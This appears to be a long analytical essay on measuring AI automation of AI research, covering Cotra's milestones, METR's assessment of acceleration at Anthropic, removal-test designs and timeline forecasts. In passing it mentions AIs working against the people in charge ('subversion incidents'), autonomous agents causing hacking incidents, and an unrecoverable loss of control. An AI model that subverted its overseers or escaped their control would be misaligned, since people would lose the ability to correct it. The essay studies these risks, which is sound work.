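Tasks that take an expert equally long can be very different for an AI. A reader of Ngo's proposal compared summarising an enormous book with spending a month designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. The designer has to build up concepts that appear nowhere on the internet. The reader expected AI to manage the summary soon but thought language models would never manage the design without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at the same time, but he expected it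 to master them closer together than people would otherwise think.

The same reader pointed out that an expert can give a quick answer that draws on years of work. The physicist Edward Witten could respond within a second to questions about string theory that were far beyond the AI of the time. Choosing a research direction may be similar, in that the decision might take an afternoon but rely on experience from many failed projects. An AI could therefore have a high rating on Ngo's scale and still be unable to do the task that research adequacy requires.

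AI researchers tend to describe AI progress by how the work is divided between people and AI. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025, and 17 described a similar progression. Field and colleagues divide it into three stages. In the first, AI speeds up research but still needs close human oversight. In the second, it handles parts of the research by itself while people still direct the work overall. In the third, it carries out complete research cycles independently.

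These stages don't depend on speed. One participant imagined coding speeding up fivefold at the first stage and three- to fivefold at the second. Cotra's milestones don't depend on speed either, as the three-task example illustrated.

The first two stages don't specify whether the AIs are adequate. The third requires at least adequacy, but it may also include parity and supremacy. A professor in the study said people would become the bottleneck at this stage and companies would try to remove them, which is close to Cotra's definition of supremacy. The agreement among the 17 is only moderate evidence that progress will follow this path, because Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found ten of the 25 participants through personal connections and recommendations.

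### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, proposed a simpler division in *Iron Makes Iron*, published in Hyperdimensional in November 2026. He thinks debates about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, mix two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened.

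Ball introduced the distinction between weak and strong recursion to interpret METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. He suspects that human researchers very often specified those tasks, working towards objectives that managers had set. If so, the finding is good evidence of weak recursion but hardly any evidence of strong recursion.

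In terms of the removal test, weak recursion requires only that research would slow down without the AIs. Strong recursion is close to research adequacy but demands more, because AIs that could make only a small improvement every few years would be adequate but might never complete a successor. Ball's division has no equivalent of parity or supremacy, so strong recursion covers both a lab whose AIs can barely build a successor and a lab whose human researchers only slow the work down.

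It is also unclear whether strong recursion is an ability or a practice. Ball defines it by what a technology can do, but then considers whether it is taking place. A lab could have AIs that are able to develop their successors and still let people make all the plans, in which case it would be capable of strong recursion but practise only the weak kind. The difference matters for Ball's concern that people should keep practical control over AI development.

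Five months earlier, according to Cunningham, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark drew a similar distinction between a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. Mint reports that AI companies disagree about whether recursive self-improvement includes any contribution by AI to improving models or only a fully autonomous process.

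A Chinese preprint of September 2026, summarised in UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, offers a finer scale. At the lower levels, people control most of the development. At the higher levels, the AI finds its own weaknesses, works out how to fix them and eventually improves its method of self-improvement. The same article describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that adjusted its own training experiments and slightly raised a language model's benchmark results over four cycles. The system showed a fair amount of self-direction, but this is poor evidence that AIs could advance the whole field without people.

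### Four differences

The frameworks differ in whether they describe what AI could do or what people let it do, how much of the economy they cover, what they compare AI with, and when somebody could check that AI has reached a stage.

| Framework | Ability or use | Domain | Comparison | When someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's milestones | Ability in research; production also needs robots already in place | AI research and AI production | Output with and without people | Mostly afterwards, unless someone runs a trial without people |
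| AI Futures ladder | Ability | Coding, then AI research, then cognitive work | Output of human coders, then the skill of top experts | In advance for coding; slowly for research taste |
| Levels of AGI: performance | Ability | One task, or most cognitive tasks | Percentiles of skilled adults | In advance, with good enough tests |
| Levels of AGI: autonomy | Use | Any task | Shares of the work | During use |
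| OpenAI's five levels | Ability | Work in general | Kinds of work | In advance, but only loosely |
| Ngo's scale | Ability | Most cognitive tasks | Experts with limited time | In advance, though long tasks make slow tests |
| Stages in Field and colleagues | Mainly use | AI research | Shares of the work | During use, by insiders |
| Ball's two kinds of recursion | Both | Any technology | Who plans and builds the successor | Weak during use; strong perhaps only afterwards |

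Cotra's comparison connects her milestones directly to consequences, which is probably the main advantage of her framework. An AI at the 99th percentile, by contrast, might have enormous effects or hardly any, depending on what it can't do. However, her milestones are harder to measure. Developers can test a model against human experts as soon as they finish training it, but measuring how much human researchers matter would require a company to stop their work, which no company will do.

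Some definitions can only be checked in hindsight. Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow AI takeoff, which Cunningham quotes, requires world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Anyone with economic statistics could check this, but only after the fast growth had begun.

Being testable in advance is also of little use to people who have no access to the system. In Field and colleagues' study, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the point expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Outsiders would then have to rely on the companies' own results for most of these scales.

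### One AI on every scale

Suppose an AI company has a model that writes code better than any human, and cheaply enough to replace all its coders. The model cannot choose research directions, and at everything else it is about as good as an unskilled person.

On the AI Futures ladder, this model is an Automated Coder. It may also be a superhuman coder, if the company can run enough copies fast enough, but it is not a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In Google DeepMind's framework, it is superhuman at one narrow task but Emerging as a general system. Its autonomy rating depends on how the company uses it. It could be an Agent when writing a program but only a Collaborator on a research project.

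On OpenAI's levels, the model is at least an agent. It might also be an innovator, because its fast coding helps people invent things, though it invents nothing itself. Ngo's scale doesn't suit the model. It could beat experts at programming projects that take them a year, but a t-AGI has to beat them at most cognitive tasks, so t might be only a few seconds, or the model might not qualify at all. The model fits the second stage in the interview study and makes weak recursion possible, but not strong recursion.

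The model has reached none of Cotra's milestones. The researchers might be several times slower without it, but if they left, nobody would choose what to work on and progress would stop. Strictly speaking, any AI can pick directions at random. If experiments needed little enough computing power, the model might occasionally find a good idea among thousands of bad ones, which would make it barely adequate. But experiments in AI research need so much that the model would more likely use up its computing power on failures.

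Suppose the next version learns to choose directions, but needs 8 days for work that takes people 2. With the other numbers from the three-task example, it goes from no milestone straight to research parity. It also reaches the last stage in the interview study, and it may be capable of strong recursion. On the AI Futures ladder it remains an Automated Coder, because its taste is still much worse than the top researcher's. Its general rating in Google DeepMind's framework doesn't change, because choosing research directions is only one of many cognitive tasks.

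## How close are AI systems now, and how could anyone tell?

Of the three quantities in the removal test, an AI company can observe only the combined output of its people and AIs. To find out what its AIs could do alone, it would have to send its researchers home for months while its rivals kept theirs working, and no leading company will do that. Cotra therefore expects AIs to reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

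Taking the AIs away is also becoming difficult. METR has measured how much AI helps software developers by having them do some of their tasks without it. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so METR thinks it has likely underestimated the benefit. As developers come to expect more from AI, they will presumably withhold more tasks.

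What remains is indirect evidence, and the most detailed comes from a single company.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It took no payment from Anthropic except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

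thezvi quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, data on the efficiency of algorithms, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AIs had carried out autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out, and Anthropic turned down a few of its requests for data.

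Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Even the researchers who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

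The main unredacted evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

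The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, adds two of METR's reservations. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

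Outsiders could not have found this acceleration by testing the publicly available models. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes on thezvi that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there had been a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate.

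METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This conclusion is the hardest of METR's to check, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

### What Anthropic would lose without its AIs

METR's investigation concerns what Anthropic would lose without its AIs. If AI alone has doubled the company's progress, removing the AIs would cut that progress in half. But adequacy depends on what the company would lose without its people, and the doubling is very little evidence of that.

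An investigator could find the same doubling at two companies that depend on their human researchers to different degrees. If one company's AIs can do every part of the research, even slowly, its work would continue at a slower pace without those researchers. Work would stop at a company whose AIs can't choose what to work on.

The figures do help locate parity. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its earlier rate, so uplift is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If AI accounts for the whole increase, uplift is 2. By the 1/s rule, Anthropic would reach parity only if its AIs could keep up more than about 50% to 60% of today's pace by themselves. METR didn't make this calculation, and all the uncertainty in METR's estimates carries over to it. If AI's share of the increase is still 80%, the AIs would have to keep up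 about 82% of the pace if progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and about 47% if it is three times as fast.

The comparison period is also a poor stand-in for work without AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of that period. Anthropic's researchers would presumably have been slower without any AI, so this calculation understates uplift and overstates the requirement for parity. If the index exaggerates the recent gains, that error pushes the uplift estimate up and the requirement down.

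Another drawback of AECI scores is that they rise when a company trains its models on more chips, even if its researchers discover nothing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to isolate the researchers' contribution. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

She notes that progress comes from both better algorithms and growth in training compute. If the pace of overall progress has doubled while compute has grown at its usual rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

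Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so making algorithms improve twice as fast takes four times as much research labour, and three times as fast takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic now needs about a tenfold uplift in labour, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

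| Measure of output | Uplift from AI | What AIs alone must exceed to reach parity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, from METR's estimates | 1.7 to 2 | 50% to 60% of today's pace |
| Progress in algorithms, from Cotra's estimates | 2 to 3 | 33% to 50% of today's pace |
| Effective research labour, from Cotra's estimates | About 10 | About 10% of today's labour |

The rows describe roughly the same threshold in different units. If AIs supplied only a tenth of today's effective labour, they would still have all the company's chips, so progress would fall by much less than nine-tenths.

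Whether AI systems have reached adequacy could depend on the measure chosen. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 implies that growth in training compute accounts for between a third and a half of progress in normal times, and between a sixth and a quarter now that the pace has doubled. AIs that could only repeat the last training run on more chips would therefore raise AECI scores at an appreciable rate without any new ideas. That might count as adequacy on the index, but not as advancing the field in Cotra's sense.

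### Twelve times as productive?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds the 12-fold average surprisingly close to her own tenfold estimate.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. METR (2026) had made similar complaints in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's own survey of technical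 workers, its staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group it examined, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate those gains.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* mentions another source of error: people use AI for low-value tasks they would not otherwise have done. Someone who gets an AI to make twenty extra charts has produced far more, but the charts may not bring the next model any closer. The post also suggests asking employees who have thought carefully about the question, instead of trying for an unbiased sample.

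Records of output avoid the problem of self-assessment but have problems of their own. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion. Agents may well write longer programs than people would, in which case the increase in code overstates the increase in work done.

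Other estimates from earlier in the year are lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. But it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning the models' scores were too close to the maximum to show further improvement.

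Much of the spread comes from people measuring different things, such as engineering speed, the value of someone's work and a company's progress. Uplift at Anthropic seems to be well above the 4/3 needed for Cotra's January milestone to come after parity, but nobody outside the company can say much more about its size.

### What AIs do by themselves

There is less evidence about AIs working without people. METR's interviewees said that AI had accelerated research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. This doesn't rule out adequacy, because a company may keep people in charge of work that its AIs could do alone, but badly. According to McCandlish's summary of the report in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded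 that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a count by Anthropic in which AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision. That figure is a poor fit for the removal test because it doesn't show whether research could continue without the people who do the rest. Even the 26% might not continue without its supervisors if they regularly notice that an experiment has gone wrong, though it might if they mostly approve what the AIs have done.

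The research intern that OpenAI announced in September works on well-defined tasks under human direction, and an AI that is good at single tasks may not be able to finish a whole project alone. If an AI needs help with half of its tasks, and a project consists of five independent tasks in a row, it would finish only about 3% of projects without help. The real share could be higher, because some of that help might be convenient rather than necessary, and an AI left alone could retry a failed task.

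Some encouraging results come from tests in which people have already chosen a question worth asking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. As Anthropic says, reproducing research is a prerequisite for doing it, but in this test someone else has already had the idea and shown that it works.

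There is a little evidence about how well AI systems judge research ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases they were more accurate than human experts. Researchers make such predictions as part of choosing a direction, but it may be harder to come up with two ideas worth comparing, or to notice that neither idea is worth considering.

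On this evidence, AI research has probably not reached parity. For that, Anthropic's AIs would have to be able to keep up about half of the present pace even though they don't make the most important contributions. Adequacy is much harder to judge. In April, Cotra thought that tens of thousands of agents might advance the field a little over several years, and the models have improved considerably since. AIs may well have reached adequacy already if small gains on benchmarks count, but the public evidence gives little reason to think so if they must keep finding new ideas after the easy ones run out. Supremacy looks far off as long as people make the most important contributions.

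### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. It was published in March 2026, a month before Cotra proposed her milestones, so the metrics were not designed with her thresholds in mind. Eleven of them are listed below, each with the threshold it is most relevant to.

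| Metric | What it could show | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of AI on research tasks | Which parts of research AIs can do alone | Adequacy |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AIs | Which of them gets further on the same task | Parity |
| Staff surveys | How much people think AI speeds them up | Parity, by way of uplift |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AIs choose what to work on | Adequacy |
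| Researchers' use of time | What people still do, and how long they spend supervising | Adequacy and supremacy |
| Reviews of past oversight | How often human checks caught real faults | Supremacy |
| Researcher headcount | Whether people are still worth their salaries | Supremacy, weakly |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to running AI workers | None directly |
| Capital's share of spending | How far money has moved from salaries to machines | None directly |
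| AI permission lists | What AIs may do without asking | None directly |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AIs work against the people in charge | None directly |

Researchers' use of time may be the most informative of these for the effort it takes to measure. Suppose a company found that its staff spent 60% of their time choosing experiments and interpreting results, the same share as a year earlier. This would suggest that its AIs had made little progress on the work that adequacy requires, however much code they wrote. If the staff instead spent most of their time approving decisions that AIs had already made, the company would have good reason to try letting some of those decisions go ahead without approval.

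Headcount is easy to measure but ambiguous. A company may dismiss researchers because AIs have made them useless or because it is short of money. It may also hire more because each now achieves ten times as much. Capital's share of spending is also ambiguous, since spending on chips can grow for years while research still depends entirely on a few well-paid people.

The metrics that are easiest to collect tend to be the least informative about the thresholds. The paper rates headcount, the distribution of computing power and capital's share as relatively easy to collect. Randomised trials take significantly more effort than evaluations or surveys, and reviews of past oversight take the most effort among the metrics the paper recommends for tracking oversight. It also recommends using the metrics together, because none corresponds perfectly to automation. For the removal test, the most useful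 combination is probably a trial that measures what AIs achieve alone and a record of what people were contributing before they left.

### Sending a few people home

A company can't remove all its researchers, but it could remove them from a few projects. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), provides part of a design for such a test. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in roughly 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

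Setting the task in advance solves two earlier problems. Participants can't hold back work they would hate to do without AI, and they can't use AI to produce more of something less valuable. Giving everyone some AI also means that nobody has to work without it. But the pilot compares two models, so its 1.8 is the advantage of one over the other, not the uplift from AI itself. The pilot's task, making a script run faster, is also easy to check, and AIs are especially good at such work.

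A removal test would need three groups working on the same problem: people with AIs, people alone, and AIs alone. Suppose the problem is to make a small language model cheaper to train, and each group has eight weeks and the same computing power. If the mixed group cuts the cost by 20%, the people alone by 10% and the AIs alone by 6%, uplift is 2 and the AIs have kept 30% of the mixed group's pace. On this problem, the AIs have reached adequacy but not parity, which would require a cut of more than 10%.

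The company would have to settle in advance the questions that Cotra leaves open, such as who gets the missing people's salaries and the missing AIs' chips. Nobody would be allowed to answer the AIs' questions or restart an agent that got stuck. Staff would still have to monitor the AIs, because autonomous agents caused several serious hacking incidents in 2026, but the monitors could be allowed to stop the project without being allowed to help it. Judges who did not know which group had produced a result could then check whether it also worked on larger models.

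Testing a single set of AIs on one research problem would be a poor guide, since research depends heavily on luck and one good idea could reverse the ranking. The company would want a dozen or more problems, and some should be as vague as the goals it gives its senior researchers. A test with a well-specified goal would not measure how well AIs choose a research direction, which is where they seem weakest. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether progress would continue. If the AIs found most of their 6% in the first week and nothing in the last four, they would probably stall in a longer test.

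Even a long trial would overstate what AIs could do if every researcher left. The AIs in the trial would use systems that people at a healthy company keep running, and could read papers that people had just published. A failure would therefore be more informative than a success. AIs that can't keep one project going with this support would surely not keep the whole field going without it, unless the project happened to suit them badly.

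Companies could also learn from ordinary interruptions. Over a long holiday, they could record how many projects kept progressing and how many stopped at a question nobody was there to answer. During an outage of the AI models, they could record how much research their staff did without the models. Because both periods are short, an outage would overstate the long-term loss from removing AIs, and a holiday might understate the loss from removing people.

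Supremacy is the only threshold companies have an obvious reason to look for. If teams that review less of their AIs' work produce better models sooner, managers will notice, and competition will encourage them to keep reviewing less. Knowing exactly when AIs became barely able to work alone gives no comparable advantage.

### Mines, chip factories and power plants

AI production is much further from adequacy, and the evidence for this is easier to see. Cotra's claim that any major sector would lose all its output without people still fits the industries that make and run AI. Building a data centre requires electricians, pipefitters and crane operators on site. Chip factories move their wafers by machine, but they need technicians when a machine fails, and so do the companies that supply their chemicals and spare parts. The roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that Cotra thought factories were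 making each year could not staff these industries even if they all worked reliably.

Production parity looks distant for a different reason, which is that people would lose little output without AI. If current AI systems raise the output of mines, fabs and power plants by 5%, people working without AI would still produce more than 95% of current output, and AIs working alone would have to match that to reach parity. AIs cannot yet manage production alone. The 5% figure is only an illustration, and it would change a great deal if the definition of AI included older industrial robots.

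A partial removal test is simpler in a factory than in a laboratory, because anyone can count the output. Some manufacturers already run "lights-out" shifts, with machines working in an empty building. A chip factory could extend such a shift from a night to a week and record whatever stopped production. The owner would have to risk ruining wafers. The test would also cover only one stage of a long supply chain, since a factory that ran unattended for a month would still be using up parts and materials that people had made.

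## When do forecasters expect each milestone?

In April, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she expected AI research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years, and that she wouldn't be "totally shocked" if it already had. She thought parity could follow a couple of years after adequacy, and that the faster research would then lead to supremacy within another year. If "a couple" means two, adequacy would come by 2028, parity around 2030 and supremacy around 2031.

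Cotra mostly describes the work needed to reach the production milestones, but her forecast for self-sufficient AI gives a rough bound on the nearest one, production adequacy. In January she thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not by early 2036. AIs can't be self-sufficient before they reach production adequacy, so on her view that milestone should also be more likely than not by then. The bound doesn't extend to production supremacy, which she places well after barely self-sufficient AI.

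### Adding up a chain

The median of a total is generally not the sum of the medians, which here is five years (two, two and one). Suppose the waits for adequacy and for parity are each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 4 years, and the wait for supremacy half a year, 1 year or 2 years. The middle values roughly follow Cotra's estimates, and the others are invented. If the waits are independent, all 27 combinations are equally likely, and the median total is six years.

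The extra year comes from the long waits. A single four-year wait pushes the total past five years, and the chance that at least one of the first two waits lasts four years is 5/9. The average total is the sum of the average waits, about 5.8 years here, but people rarely quote averages.

The waits may also share a cause. A shortage of chips would slow every stage, and so would a deliberate slowdown. In the extreme case all three waits are short, all are middling or all are long:

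| How the waits are related | Median total | Chance of 3 years or less | Chance of more than 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 years | 7% | 11% |
| All short, all middling or all long | 5 years | 33% | 33% |

If the waits between milestones share a common cause, their medians do add up to the median of the total wait, but very early and very late dates are both much more likely than if the waits were independent. A forecaster who assumes independence will therefore be too confident about the date of the last milestone.

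Waits can also offset one another, since parity may come soon after adequacy when a hard task has delayed adequacy. In the example, a four-year wait for adequacy might always come with a one-year wait for parity, and the reverse. Parity would then always arrive after four or five years.

Some milestones might never be reached. If each of the six had an 11% chance of never following the one before, the chance of ever reaching the last would be just under 50%, so that milestone would have no median date.

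### Cotra's revisions

In January, Cotra published predictions on Planned Obsolescence for what would happen by December 31, 2026. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated, a 5% chance that an AI could beat the world's leading expert in any domain using a similar amount of time and money, and a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI. She gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control, in which even a highly coordinated effort by the US military could not destroy the AIs or bring them back under control.

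These numbers also imply how long the gaps between milestones would be. In Cotra's main scenario for expert-beating AI in 2026, full automation arrived around the middle of the year and a rapid intelligence explosion followed. If expert-beating AI could only come after full automation, her numbers imply that full automation in 2026 had a 50% chance of leading to it by the end of that year. If full automation was also equally likely to arrive on any day of 2026, and the gap was always the same length, that gap would be six months.

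The 10% is also compatible with her later dates. If the chance of full automation stayed at 10% a year, the cumulative chance would take about six and a half years to reach 50%, in the middle of 2032. Her April estimates put full automation between parity and supremacy, in 2030 or 2031. She presumably expected the yearly chance to rise, or had moved to earlier dates by April.

She had become less sure that AIs still needed people. In January she thought that technical progress would "basically grind to a halt" if a company fired its staff and had AIs do the work. In April she still thought so, but added that it was "not entirely obvious". Between these two posts she published another, titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Her November estimate of AI's uplift at Anthropic is about the present pace and doesn't give a date for any milestone.

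She has erred in both directions. In her December 2024 predictions for 2025, she overestimated AI's scores on almost every benchmark. But she underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. To correct her milestone dates for past bias, one would have to decide whether doing without human researchers is more like raising a benchmark score or selling a useful product.

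Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a reason to move a typical expert's dates earlier, though a weaker one for milestones that depend on whatever AIs are worst at.

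### The AI Futures Project returns to 2027

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. Their median dates were somewhat later because they spread the probability of a later arrival over many years. In December 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point.

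During 2026 the dates moved back:

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029 | SAR around 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

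*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) explained the April change. Kokotajlo and Lifland relied mainly on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AIs can complete at a given success rate. They had thought it was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

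If time horizons grow exponentially at a constant rate, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months shortens the wait for any given horizon by 27%. Reducing the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. Their model is more complicated, but much of the revision evidently came from a judgement about how long a horizon is needed, which no measurement of present AIs can settle.

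By August the forecasters wanted a method that didn't depend on this judgement, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) they preferred to extrapolate uplift in coding. They subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. An uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5, until it reached the level they expect of an Automated Coder. Their dates became only slightly earlier.

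The large change came on November 10, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI was now making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the project's, had put the chance of this by November below 4%. All the forecasters now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

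The forecasters describe the present acceleration as five months ahead of their old scenario, AI 2027. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, explains that when they reproduced the scenario's rough trends in their model, they found a 1.7-fold speed-up only in about April 2027. Yet in April 2026 Kokotajlo had considered a world moving about 65% as fast as AI 2027. That figure came from grading the scenario's predictions for 2025, whereas the five-month lead reported in November concerns only how much AI speeds up progress.

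### Several methods, one report

Lifland and colleagues forecast the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Run the project's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
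| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |

The February date depends on a small set of unusual runs. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than one run in 25 would have passed the filter. In the runs that pass, AIs usually already have the research taste of a median human researcher, and automation then speeds up the remaining progress. When the forecasters also required runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later, because the runs that fit both figures grow more slowly.

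The simpler methods extrapolate from staff reports, research taste or automation levels. They leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the dates too early.

Agreement among these methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic and two rely directly on METR's estimate of the speed-up. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, the filter keeps the wrong runs. 凤凰网 reports that the forecasters distinguish the rise in benchmark scores, which outsiders can check against a published curve, from AI's share of the acceleration, for which METR could publish far less evidence.

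The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. For example, someone might give an SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If they think a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, their overall probability is 50%. Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments did this, an SAR might not arrive in 2027 even if the forecast was sound.

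### Greenblatt, Christiano and the dissenters

Greenblatt has also revised his forecasts in both directions in response to evidence. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted that progress that year had been somewhat faster than usual but without the very large jumps he had thought reasonably likely. In his later post for Redwood Research, he moved towards expecting faster progress in 2026. He had expected AIs' time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be 20 times as long. He reasoned that if AIs are already that useful for such work, they should also be speeding up research more.

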